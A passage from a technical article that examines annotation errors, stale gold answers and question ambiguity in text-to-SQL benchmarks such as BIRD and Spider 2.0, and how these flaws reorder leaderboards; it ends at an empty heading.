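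SpotIt applied a stricter test to many more questions, and the rankings changed more. The system with the highest EX score dropped to third place and the third-place system dropped to sixth, while the bottom four kept their places. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.88. The top five systems' EX scores were within about two points of each other, so even modest differences in how many of their queries SpotIt refuted could reorder them. But most of the refutations in the sample came from faulty gold queries, so the new order is not necessarily more accurate.

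## Errors in gold queries and what they do to rankings

Execution accuracy counts an answer as right if it matches the gold query's result. If the gold query is wrong, a correct answer scores 0 and an answer that repeats the annotator's mistake scores 1. Suppose the small company's annotator writes this gold query for "How many customers ordered last quarter?"

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer)
FROM orders
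WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30';
```

The gold query returns 6 because it counts each customer once per order. Only three customers ordered, and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` would return 3. No reasonable reading of the question gives 6, so the gold query is wrong.

An annotator who leaves out refunds in the gold query for "Who was our best customer last quarter?" hasn't made a mistake. Revenue without refunds is one of several defensible readings, and the question doesn't specify which one the manager wants. A benchmark team can replace a wrong gold query, but when the question is at fault, the team has to reword it or accept more than one answer. Auditors often count both wrong and defensible gold queries as annotation errors, which makes their headline error rates easy to misread.

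### Four kinds of error

Jin and Zhu sort errors by what the gold query conflicts with. Some queries contradict the question. One Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's `ST_POINT` function takes the longitude first, but the gold query gives the latitude first, so it looks for weather in north-western Ukraine.

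Other queries fit the question but not the data. In BIRD's database of Californian schools, some rows describe school districts instead of individual schools, and the `rtype` column shows which are which. The annotators had labelled this column "unuseful", so their gold queries about schools leave out the condition `rtype = 'S'` and include districts in the results. An auditor who read only the question and the query would not notice the error.

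A gold query can also rest on wrong domain knowledge. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The external knowledge equates these grades with "K-12", and the gold query ranks the schools by K-12 enrolment. But K-12 includes kindergarten, so the ranking counts children the question excludes.

The last group consists of ambiguous questions, including those that leave the output format open. One question refers to the "doctor's diagnosis" of a patient, but the patients and examinations tables each have a diagnosis column, and neither the question nor the external knowledge specifies which to use.

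| Conflict | BIRD Mini-Dev, 263 faulty items | Spider 2.0-Snow, 76 faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Query against question | 77 | 37 |
| Query against data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Query against domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |

The columns add up to more than the number of faulty items because one item can have several errors. Misunderstood data is the most common problem in both benchmarks.

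### How the auditors found the errors

Jin and Zhu first ran an agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that checks an item by running its own queries. For the BIRD question "What percentage of cards without power are in French?", the agent found that 14,892 of the 31,053 cards without power, or 48%, had a French translation. The gold query returns 13% because it joins each card to its translations and then counts the card once per language. The agent described the discrepancy and proposed a new query. Running the agent cost an average of $0.44 per BIRD item.

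Two of the study's four authors independently checked every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the disagreements. They confirmed 228 of 274 flags on BIRD Mini-Dev (83%) and 70 of 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow (89%). They then looked for the same patterns in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors that the company Arcwise had found in an earlier manual review.

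The four people who judged the flags found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev items (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public gold queries (62.8%). These rates could be too high or too low. The four had built the agent and could see its arguments, which may have led them to count some borderline cases as errors. But they did not examine every unflagged item from scratch, so they probably missed some errors.

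Earlier audits had found fewer errors. Zhu and Choi report that Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) detected errors in 18.2% of a subset of BIRD's training questions, mostly from ties, unclear column references and false assumptions about the data. In the financial part of BIRD's development set, Wretblad and colleagues (2024) found noise in 15% to 49% of items, depending on the database. Arcwise's list for Mini-Dev covered 161 items, or 32.3%. These figures don't show a trend because the samples and standards differ, but careful review clearly doesn't remove all errors. The organisers had checked every question for the cleaned development set of 2023, according to the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

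### What the 52.8% includes

The 52.8% is the share of items that are faulty, and a faulty item can still have a defensible gold query. Excluding all 78 ambiguous items leaves 185, or 37% of Mini-Dev. This is a lower bound on the share of items with at least one of the other three patterns, since an ambiguous question can also have a wrong query.

Another estimate comes from two corrected versions of Mini-Dev that Jin and Zhu released, building on Arcwise's work. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries and leaves the questions and external knowledge unchanged. The other version, which Zhu and Choi call Arcwise-Plat-Full, corrects all three.

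| Corrected part | Arcwise-Plat-SQL | Arcwise-Plat-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Gold query | 80 (16.1%) | 132 (26.5%) |
| Question | 0 | 88 (17.7%) |
| External knowledge | 0 | 97 (19.4%) |

Only 16.1% of the gold queries needed a change to answer the item as written. The K-12 question shows why this is so much lower than 52.8%. In the full version, the auditors changed the question to ask about K-12, which made the enrolment column correct. In the SQL-only version, they kept the column because the external knowledge specified it. In both versions, they added a missing filter that excludes districts.

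The lower figures may also be too low. The audit found 152 items whose query conflicts with the data or schema, but even the full version changes only 132 gold queries. Either the auditors resolved some of these conflicts by rewording the question, or some errors remain in the corrected versions. Overall, about half of Mini-Dev's items appear to have some fault, and between a sixth and a third appear to need a new gold query.

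### Changes to Spider 2.0 since the audit

The 62.8% rate for Spider 2.0-Snow is for the benchmark as of 20 August 2025. Jin and Zhu note that its gold queries changed on 29 October 2025, so the rate may no longer hold. In their news log for that day, Lei and colleagues mention a repair to the evaluation code but not the gold queries. The audit also covers only 121 of the 547 questions, and the maintainers chose which gold queries to publish, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

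An earlier update by Lei and colleagues, in July 2025, rewrote questions to remove ambiguities but helped little. Jin, Choi and colleagues had audited the older wording in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* and found errors in 80 of the 121 items (66.1%). The update changed 71 of these questions but reduced the number of faulty items only to 76, since a clearer question doesn't correct a wrong query. It also introduced new errors in six items. For example, one question asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths among riders with and without helmets, and the rewrite added a formula that divides deaths by collisions. A collision can kill more than one person, so the result could exceed 100%.

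### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

Jin and Zhu tested how these errors affect a leaderboard by drawing 100 random questions from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and correcting 48 of them. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions, 17 pieces of external knowledge and one schema description. They then ran all 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, once on the original questions and once on the corrected ones. They had also added rows to the database for six questions, but this hardly affected the order of the systems.

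The average score rose from 62.4% to 70.5%, but the gains were very uneven. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. These six moved furthest or had started at the top:

| System | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
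| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |

GSR gained two points but fell nine places because most of the others gained more. The rank correlation between the original and corrected orders was 0.32 (p = 0.23), where 0 means no relationship.

CHESS improved mainly because its correct answers had been marked wrong due to errors in the original gold queries. On 12 questions, it went from wrong to right when the auditors corrected only the gold query. For 11 of them, the query CHESS had written for the original question already matched the corrected gold query. Five of the 12 gold queries had the same fault as the customer count above, a missing `DISTINCT` inside `COUNT`. OpenSearch-SQL lost points because its wrong answers had been marked correct. Jin and colleagues found that it had left out `DISTINCT` on four of those five questions, as the annotators had, and had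 received credit for it.

The auditors also scored the systems on a version with only the gold queries repaired. The average was 70.4%, almost the same as on the fully corrected set, which suggests that clearer questions contributed little to the average gain. CHESS scored 80% on this version. Clearer wording still mattered for some systems. MAC-SQL scored 70% with repaired gold queries and 75% when the questions and external knowledge were also repaired.

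### How much 100 questions can show

A score on a random sample of questions is an estimate of the score on all such questions. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For CHESS's original 62%, this gives √(0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so it runs from roughly 52% to 72%. Fifteen of the 16 original scores fall within that range.

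The change in CHESS's score is much more certain than the score itself, because both runs used the same questions. Among the corrected questions, 26 of its answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 samples. The corrected questions account for a net gain of 22 points, but the score rose by only 19, so CHESS must have lost three points on questions the auditors left alone. This is probably because language models don't always write the same query twice.

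The ranks are far less certain. Eight systems had original scores between 56% and 60%, so four questions separated ninth place from last. MAC-SQL started in this group, and two more correct answers would have lifted it from fourteenth place to a tie for ninth before any corrections. The nine-place change therefore suggests a bigger difference than the scores support.

The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 systems. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7. The p-value of 0.23 means that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero almost a quarter of the time. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the two rankings are related.

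Sampling error cannot explain the reordering on these 100 questions, however, because the sample was the same before and after the corrections. It only limits how far the result extends to the other 1,434 questions. The uncorrected sample ranked the systems much as the full development set does, with a correlation of 0.85, so it doesn't seem to have been an unusual draw. Contextual-SQL led CHESS by 11 points before the corrections and trailed it by 10 afterwards. A swing that large is good evidence that label errors can favour one system over another. CHESS comes first in all four corrected versions that Jin and Zhu tried, but all four use the same 100 questions, so the results are only weak evidence that it is the best of the 16 systems.

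Zhu and Choi later ran OpenSearch-SQL and GenaSQL on all 498 Arcwise-Plat questions, using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. OpenSearch-SQL scored 82.9% on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and GenaSQL 81.7%, although GenaSQL had been 12 points ahead on the corrected sample of 100. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the questions and the model both changed, but the earlier gap is not a reliable basis for choosing between the two systems.

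### Errors in the training questions

Leaderboard systems often learn from BIRD's training questions, so errors in those questions can affect the systems themselves as well as their scores. Zhu and Choi sampled about 2,500 of these questions and audited them more strictly than the development questions. An expert checked each item against a 15-point list before reading an LLM reviewer's report, and a second expert then checked the corrections. In the first round, 16.2% of corrections failed the second expert's check, and some items took four rounds.

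The experts found a wrong gold query in 52.1% of items and at least one error of any kind in 61.1%. Some mistakes are clear, such as a gold query that looks for tweets with more than 10 likes when the question asks about users who have posted one with over 1,000. Whether others count as errors depends on the auditor's standard. For example, the checklist requires a query to return every tied row, but a more lenient auditor might accept a query that returns one of them. The corrected questions form a dataset called BIRD-Platinum.

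The LLM reviewer, which also used o3, was right in 90.6% of its error reports (its precision) but caught only 24.5% of the errors that the experts eventually found (its recall). On Mini-Dev, Jin and Zhu's agent had found 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors (85.7%), but Arcwise's list was probably easier to match because it contained only what one earlier review had noticed. The reviewer's low recall suggests that Mini-Dev's 52.8% is an undercount by the stricter standard, since its auditors relied on the agent to decide which items to examine most closely.

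Zhu and Choi then fine-tuned the language model Kimi-K2.6 on the corrected questions, using the reward described earlier, which also checks equivalence and the use of external knowledge. This raised the model's score on Arcwise-Plat-SQL by more than seven points. The same training on the original BIRD questions lowered the score by 7.0 points, even though there were almost four times as many original questions as corrected ones.

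### Why scores can exceed 80%

A system can score above 80% on a benchmark with errors in half of its items, because many of those errors don't lower its score. On Mini-Dev, 418 of the 498 original gold queries (84%) needed no correction if the question and external knowledge were left unchanged. A system that followed every item as written, and chose the annotators' reading wherever the question was ambiguous, could therefore score about 84% without copying any wrong query. On the K-12 question, for instance, it only has to follow the external knowledge.

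Systems can also earn points on the remaining items by making the same mistakes as the annotators. In one of Zhu and Choi's experiments, a model trained on uncorrected data applied `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it. Asked how many of the small company's customers ordered last quarter, such a model would probably return six, and that answer would score 1 if the annotator had made the same mistake. The annotators' habits appear in both the training and the test questions, so a system that has learned them has an advantage over one that writes correct SQL.

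The re-test fits this explanation, though not perfectly. Contextual-SQL chooses its answers with a model trained on BIRD's entire training set, and OpenSearch-SQL gives its model similar training examples with each question. Both lost points after the corrections. CHESS, which uses neither fine-tuning nor worked examples, gained 19 points. But OmniSQL gained nine points even though its training data include BIRD's, so exposure to the training set doesn't by itself determine whether a system gains or loses points.

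A wrong query can also earn points by returning the gold result by luck, as about a third of the rewarded queries did in Zhu and Choi's training run. The top entry on Lei and colleagues' Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard scores 90.31%, although a system can pass seven of the audited questions only by deleting quotation marks that the question doesn't mention. A system could reach such a score by learning the benchmark's conventions, especially since the maintainers released gold answers for self-evaluation in December 2024. The score alone doesn't show how much any particular system did this.

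### The latest standings and the human score

In late August 2026 the top score on the BIRD leaderboard was 82%, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. The best score in 2024 had been around 70%. In June 2026 The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gave the following figures for BIRD:

| System | Execution accuracy |
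|---|---|
| Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | about 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |

BIRD also has a track for single trained models, which restricts complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks. Google Cloud had earlier announced a leading score of 76.13 there. Scores on this track are a better measure of the model itself than main leaderboard scores, which may depend a good deal on the scaffold.

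In a chart of results on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, a corrected test, Zhu and colleagues also put GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. These scores don't mean that either model would beat the 82% on the official leaderboard. On the same corrected test, ReViSQL, their fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, scores 91.4% with a single query per question and 93.0% when it writes 16 and picks one whose result is the most common.

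ReViSQL compares its score of 93.0% with a human score of 92.96% from BIRD, which attributes it to data engineers and database students who had the external knowledge. The human score is only a proxy here, because those people answered questions from BIRD's hidden test set and were graded against the original gold queries. ReViSQL answered different questions, from Mini-Dev, and was graded against corrected gold queries. People might score higher on the corrected questions, since they would no longer lose points for avoiding the annotators' mistakes. They might also score lower, if they had shared some of those mistakes or if the Mini-Dev questions are harder.

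Even if the human score were perfectly matched, ReViSQL's 93.0% and the human proxy's 92.96% would be a tie, because one question on this test is worth 0.2 points and the difference is less than a single answer. The 95% confidence interval for ReViSQL runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. Zhu and Choi therefore call the model statistically indistinguishable from the human proxy in their technical report, while Zhu and colleagues say in their announcement that it exceeds the human mark. The test does support the claim that ReViSQL beats the older systems on corrected questions, where the best of the five tested scored 82.9%.

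At this level, most of the remaining failures are not clear mistakes. Zhu and Choi examined 64 failures across the two Arcwise-Plat versions and judged that in 44 of them (69%) the model had chosen a valid reading that differed from the gold query's. For a question about "Fresno schools", for example, the gold query used the county and the model used the city. Zhu and Choi were classifying their own model's failures, so they may have been generous. But in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) similarly traced over two-thirds of apparent failures on other benchmarks to flawed labels. So even after wrong gold queries are replaced, top scores depend largely on guessing which defensible reading the annotators chose.

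### Gold answers that go out of date

A gold answer can also be right when the annotators save it and wrong a few months later. Suppose they ask which customer brought in the most revenue last quarter, leaving out refunds, and save the result, Birch. The company then enters a late order from Cole for 200, the seventh order from the earlier example. Cole now leads with 800, so a system that queries the current table returns Cole and scores 0. The gold query is still correct, and if the evaluator reran it on the same day as the system's query, both would return Cole.

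Spider 2.0 is exposed to this problem because some of its databases are live and its evaluator compares results with saved tables. Most outside users can't re-run the gold queries, since the maintainers have published only about 120 of them for 547 questions. Emergence AI attributed 20 of its 32 mismatches on Spider 2.0-Snow to changed data. Its examples include a home price index that moved from 6.55 to 6.8 and location IDs that switched to a new format. Some datasets keep only a rolling window of recent records, so the rows behind the saved answer no longer exist.

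Of the other 12 mismatches, five came from differences between Snowflake and BigQuery, the system for which annotators had originally written many of the queries. Three involved databases whose owners had withdrawn access, and four were errors by Emergence AI's own system. The company blames the benchmark for the other 28 of the 32 mismatches.

Some cases on its list are unconvincing. One of the 20 "data drift" cases returned the same rows in a different order, and another concerned data that had never been available in Snowflake. In a third, the sign of an Ethereum balance had changed. An outsider would need a copy of the old data to tell whether the cause was drift or an error in the query.

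The maintainers' log supports the general point but not the individual cases. In January 2025, Lei and colleagues directed users to a record of changes to the evaluation examples and warned that the changes would affect leaderboard results. Their later news entries report rewritten questions and repaired evaluation code but no changes to the source databases, so the entries neither confirm nor contradict Emergence AI's count.

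Emergence AI responded with Spider2-E, its own version of the benchmark, which drops 23 questions affected by changed or missing data and leaves 524. It also rejects answers with hardcoded values and treats empty results consistently. Removing questions that nobody can answer is reasonable, but the company selected these from its own system's mismatches. If that system ran on all 547 questions, its match rate was 94.1%, and dropping the 23 alone would raise it to 98.3%. Another system may have passed some of the dropped questions, perhaps because it ran before the data changed, and it would lose that credit. Storing a frozen copy of each database with the gold answers would avoid this selection and let every team query the same rows.

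## Questions with more than one reasonable reading

An evaluation can mark a good answer wrong, even with a correct, up-to-date gold query, if the question has another reasonable reading. In "Who was our best customer last quarter?", "best" could mean at least three things: highest gross revenue, highest revenue after refunds or most orders. Several research groups have defined what makes a question ambiguous, collected such questions and tested whether systems can find all the readings.

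### A definition that depends on the data

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, adapted a definition from Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues' *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* (2024):

question s is ambiguous on database D if and only if |f(s)| ≥ 2

Here D includes the data as well as the schema, and f(s) is the set of non-equivalent queries that acceptably answer s. Saparina and Lapata treat two queries as non-equivalent if their results differ in more than layout or format.

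On the small company's six orders, the query for revenue without refunds and the query for number of orders both return Birch, so they count as one reading and f(s) has two members instead of three. Once someone enters order 7, Cole's late purchase for 200, the first query returns Cole and f(s) has three members.

The manager's question is ambiguous either way, but suppose the manager instead asks, "Leaving out refunds, who was our best customer last quarter?" Birch ranks first by both revenue and number of orders, so the question is unambiguous by this definition. It becomes ambiguous when order 7 arrives, even though its wording is the same.

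Floratou and colleagues avoid this by calling two queries equivalent only if they agree on every possible database. But under their definition, a question can count as ambiguous when no user would consider it so. For example, `status <> 'refunded'` and `status = 'paid'` count as different readings even at a company whose only statuses are `paid` and `refunded`.

Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, prefer to count two readings as different only if they give different answers on the current data. Otherwise, they argue, the choice between them doesn't affect what the user sees. That is sensible when a manager asks a question once, but not when someone saves the query in a dashboard, where it will run again on new data.

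A better definition would compare queries on databases the company could plausibly have, including next quarter's. It would also need a criterion for which readings are acceptable, since both definitions take them as given by f. People don't agree on this. Floratou and colleagues asked two annotators to mark the ambiguous questions among the 272 in KaggleDBQA, an existing benchmark. At least one annotator marked 112 questions (41%), but the two agreed on only about 62% of all 272. These figures imply that only about nine questions were marked by both.

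Floratou and colleagues conclude that a definition should take into account how likely each reading is. One could call a question ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent readings each satisfy

P(q | s, D) ≥ t

where P(q | s, D) is the share of people asking s about D who would mean q, and t is a threshold such as 10%. Estimating those shares would require large studies of users, which is probably why the existing datasets rely on a list of acceptable readings instead.

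The list also needs limits. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats choices about ties and rounding as conventions and gives the system written rules for them. Otherwise, nearly every question would be ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata likewise exclude uncertainty about the output format.

### Ambiguous, under-specified and unanswerable questions

An ambiguous question has at least two readings that call for different queries, as the manager's question does. An under-specified question leaves out a detail that the query must specify. For example, "Which customers placed large orders?" doesn't define "large". A minimum of 400 selects Acme and Cole, while a minimum of 300 also selects Birch. An unanswerable question needs data that the database doesn't contain. The company's only table has no addresses, so no query can answer "Which of our customers are in Leeds?"

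The first two categories overlap, because "best" is also a term that the company could define. The difference matters most for what a system can do next, since it can list three meanings of "best" but not every possible threshold. Hu and colleagues therefore offer users a multiple-choice question for meanings and a slider for thresholds, although they call both cases ambiguity.

"Which customer was least satisfied?" is harder to classify because it could be either unanswerable or under-specified. The table records no satisfaction scores, so the question may be unanswerable. But Acme is the only customer with a refund, and someone at the company might accept refunds as a sign of dissatisfaction. In that case the question is under-specified, because it doesn't define "satisfied".

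*PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) separates ambiguous questions from unanswerable ones by whether the database has a relevant column. It classes a question about "underage" patients as ambiguous, because the database records ages and only the cut-off is missing. A question about a team from a town known for tin mining is unanswerable, because no column describes mining. This rule works for both examples but doesn't settle how to classify the satisfaction question, where a column is relevant but doesn't measure what the user asked about.

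PRACTIQ contains about 2,800 conversations, which Dong and colleagues built from Spider by changing its databases but not its questions. To make "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" ambiguous, for example, a language model replaced the capacity column with separate columns for standing and seating capacity. To make questions unanswerable, they removed the column the user asks for, the column needed for a filter, or the value to search for. A fourth group of unanswerable questions needs data from tables that no shared column connects.

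It is debatable whether a missing value makes a question ambiguous. If Dunn doesn't appear in the `orders` table, the answer to "How many orders did Dunn place?" is zero, unless the company stores Dunn's orders under another name.

Dong and colleagues first test whether a system can assign each question to one of nine categories: four ambiguous, four unanswerable and one answerable. The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 77% of the time when given the relevant cell values and three examples per category. SQL experts chose the intended category for 88% of a sample, so some of the model's apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. Dong and colleagues then give the system a clarification from the user and grade the query it writes by execution accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 71% on the ambiguous and unanswerable questions after clarification, and 79% on the answerable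 ones.

Questions that partly match a database are more dangerous than completely unrelated ones, which are easier to reject. When Floratou and colleagues put Spider's questions to a crime database, GPT-4 recognised that it could answer none of them, while GPT-3.5 recognised this for only 60%. In one of their examples of a partial match, a table of singers has a `year` column that records when each singer's first album came out. A system asked how many singers died of covid in 2021 could easily filter on that column, and the query would run and return a plausible but wrong number.

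### Ambiguity in the wording

AMBROSIA covers scope, attachment and vagueness. Scope ambiguity concerns words such as "each" and "every". "Which order statuses does each customer have?" can ask for a list for each customer:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer, status
FROM orders;
```

It can also ask for the statuses that all customers have in common:

```sql
SELECT status
FROM orders
GROUP BY status
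HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT customer) =
       (SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders);
```

The first query returns four rows, including Acme's refund. The second returns only "paid". Linguists call these the distributive and the collective reading.

With attachment ambiguity, it is unclear which part of the sentence a phrase belongs to. In "Show Birch's orders and Acme's orders of at least 400", the minimum may apply to both customers:

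```sql
SELECT order_id
FROM orders
WHERE customer IN ('Birch', 'Acme') AND amount >= 400;
```

Or it may apply only to Acme:

```sql
SELECT order_id
FROM orders
WHERE customer = 'Birch'
   OR (customer = 'Acme' AND amount >= 400);
```

The first query returns orders 1 and 2, and the second returns orders 1 to 5.

Saparina and Lapata use "vagueness" for a general word that covers several more specific things in the database. If the company kept a `customers` table with a phone number and an email address, "What are Acme's contact details?" could mean either:

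```sql
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = 'Acme';
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'Acme';
```

AMBROSIA would usually add a third reading that returns both. Its sense of "vague" is narrower than the everyday one, which would also cover "large orders" when no threshold is given.

Saparina and Lapata generated new databases that would support every reading of a question. They chose 16 domains, such as banking and health, and had a small language model propose concepts that would support each kind of ambiguity. For scope ambiguity, for example, several gyms had to offer different classes but have one in common, such as yoga. They rejected 53% of the proposals, had the model build tables from the rest, and filtered the results by hand, which left 846 databases. Annotators wrote or reworded the questions and stated each reading in plain English. Templates supplied the SQL for scope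 and attachment, and experts wrote it for vagueness. The gold queries for each question had to return different, non-empty results. The dataset has 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 readings.

### Ambiguity in the schema

A question can be clear to the person asking it and become ambiguous only because of how the company stores its data. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) introduced *AmbiQT*, a dataset that covers four kinds of this ambiguity. The examples below assume that the small company has a few more tables and columns.

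| Kind | Question | One query | Another query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | What is the date of order 6? | `SELECT order_date FROM orders WHERE order_id = 6` | `SELECT delivery_date FROM orders WHERE order_id = 6` |
| Table | How many customers do we have? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM clients` |
| Join | List our customers' names and addresses. | `SELECT name, email_address FROM customers` | `SELECT c.name, d.postal_address FROM customers c JOIN customer_details d ON c.name = d.name` |
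| Precomputed aggregate | What is Acme's total revenue? | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Acme'` | `SELECT total FROM customer_totals WHERE customer = 'Acme'` |

Tables with overlapping names often come from merging databases, and a warehouse may store precomputed totals to save time. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) gives another example, "Show German books", which could mean books by German authors or from German publishers. It observes that the competing tables and columns nearly always describe closely related concepts.

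Bhaskar and colleagues modified Spider's schemas to create more than 3,000 examples, each with two gold queries. For column and table ambiguity, they replaced a name with two synonyms supplied by ChatGPT. For joins, they copied a column into a separate table, and for precomputed aggregates, they added a table of averages, totals and extremes.

This method can duplicate information that a well-designed database would store only once. If the stored total for Acme is also 900, the two queries in the last row give the same answer, so the question isn't ambiguous by AMBROSIA's definition. It becomes ambiguous if the stored total is out of date or leaves out refunds.

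### Scoring a system that returns several queries

When a question has several gold queries, an evaluator can check how many of them the system found. AMBROSIA uses these measures:

recall = gold readings that the system found / all gold readings

precision = returned queries that match a gold reading / all returned queries

Full coverage, which AMBROSIA calls AllFound, is the share of ambiguous questions with a recall of 1. Suppose the manager's question has the three gold readings from the running example, and the table includes order 7, so that each returns a different customer. Three systems would score as follows:

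| Queries returned | Recall | Precision | All readings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue only | 1/3 | 1 | no |
| The three gold readings | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The three gold readings and two wrong queries | 1 | 3/5 | yes |

On the original six orders, a system could skip the "revenue without refunds" reading and still find every gold result, because counting orders also returns Birch.

AmbiQT reports how often a system's top five queries include at least one of the two gold queries and how often they include both. It doesn't penalise the other queries, but AMBROSIA's precision metric does. Yin and colleagues use a stricter "perfect match" score that requires every gold result and no additional ones, so only the second system in the table would pass.

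A penalty makes sense because users have to read every extra option, and a system that listed five meanings for "How many orders came in during 2023?" would be tiresome. However, the penalty is fair only if the list of gold readings is complete. "Best customer" could also mean the one with the largest average order, which is Cole on the original data. A system that offered this reading would lose precision because the annotators hadn't thought of it. Something similar happened in one of Yin and colleagues' tests, where their system looked for lobbies and terraces that could hold at least 500 people, but the gold query required a size of exactly 500.

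### Results from 2023 to 2026

Early systems usually found one reading of a question and repeated it across their queries. In 2023, ChatGPT's five best queries included at least one of the two gold queries for 53% to 78% of AmbiQT questions, depending on the kind of ambiguity, but included both for only 9% to 37%. In one example, a schema had two columns for a student's name, `full_name` and `given_name`. All five queries from a smaller model, T5-3B, used `given_name` or a column that didn't exist.

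AMBROSIA's first results, in 2024, were even lower. The best model, Llama 3-70B, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions and found all readings for 1.9% of them, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o. When Llama found a correct reading, it used the distributive reading for over 80% of scope ambiguities and applied the shared condition to both items in more than 97% of attachment ambiguities.

*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) separates finding readings from writing SQL. For "return the rating of each hotel", a language model first lists the meanings it can find, such as the number of stars, as ordinary sentences. A second model, trained to fill gaps in this list, might add guest reviews, or both kinds of rating. A third model then writes a query for each sentence. Even when the third model received AMBROSIA's own list of readings, it wrote correct SQL for all of them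 on only 49% of questions, so writing the SQL was also difficult.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, later trained a single model, IntentRL, to produce readings and queries together. Its reward on ambiguous questions is recall, which encourages it to find more readings. On unambiguous questions it is precision, which discourages it from inventing them. Both methods in the lower half of this table had trained on AMBROSIA but not on AmbiQT:

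| Method | Full coverage on AMBROSIA | Full coverage on AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting Qwen3 4B | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Prompting Qwen3 235B | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Listing readings before writing SQL | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| IntentRL, based on Qwen3 4B | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The AMBROSIA figures come from only 131 ambiguous questions, but a gain this large is well beyond sampling error. The lower score on AmbiQT suggests some of the gain is specific to the kind of data IntentRL trained on.

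In 2026, Yin and colleagues at the bank Capital One published a method called adversarial intent resolution, which needs no such training. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", one agent proposes the most likely reading, in which the price applies to both. A second agent must find a different reading that the question still supports, in this case that the price applies only to the wellness programs. The system runs both queries, which return two and six rows. Because the results differ, it keeps both readings and drafts a clarifying question. If the results had been the same, it would have dropped one of the readings.

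They compared this system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with IntentRL on 440 AMBROSIA questions, 309 of which were unambiguous, so the scores are not comparable with the 74.1% above.

| What the model sees | Measure | Adversarial intent resolution | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and data | All gold results found | 75.8% | 82.3% |
| Schema and data | Perfect match | 49.1% | 20.2% |
| Schema only | All gold results found | 70.1% | 66.4% |
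| Schema only | Perfect match | 46.4% | 23.2% |

The schema-only test is more relevant to companies that can't send their data to an outside model, and the new method does better on it by both measures. The gap in perfect matches calls for some caution, because the published results for IntentRL are inconsistent. Yin and colleagues counted about three different results per question from it, while Saparina and Lapata reported a precision of 74.7% on unambiguous questions. A system that usually returned three different results could not reach that precision, so the two teams probably ran IntentRL or counted its output differently. The new method is also slow, at about 40 seconds per question.

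### The argument against a single gold query

These datasets accept several gold queries, while most text-to-SQL benchmarks accept one. The case against that practice has four steps:

1. Some questions have at least two reasonable readings that return different results.
2. The gold query expresses only one of them.
3. Nothing the system receives shows which one.
4. A system can therefore choose a reasonable reading, write correct SQL for it and still fail to match the gold result.

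On these questions, a mismatch doesn't show that the system made an error unless the external knowledge specifies which reading to use. For instance, it may define the best customer as the one with the highest revenue after refunds. A system that ranks customers by gross revenue has then ignored an instruction, and the benchmark should mark its answer wrong.

How much ambiguous questions affect a total score depends on how many there are. In their audit, Jin and Zhu classed 78 of BIRD Mini-Dev's 498 items as ambiguous. If each had exactly two readings with different results, a system that chose a reading at random and always wrote correct SQL for it would lose about 39 questions, or about eight percentage points.

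### Whether one reading is obvious

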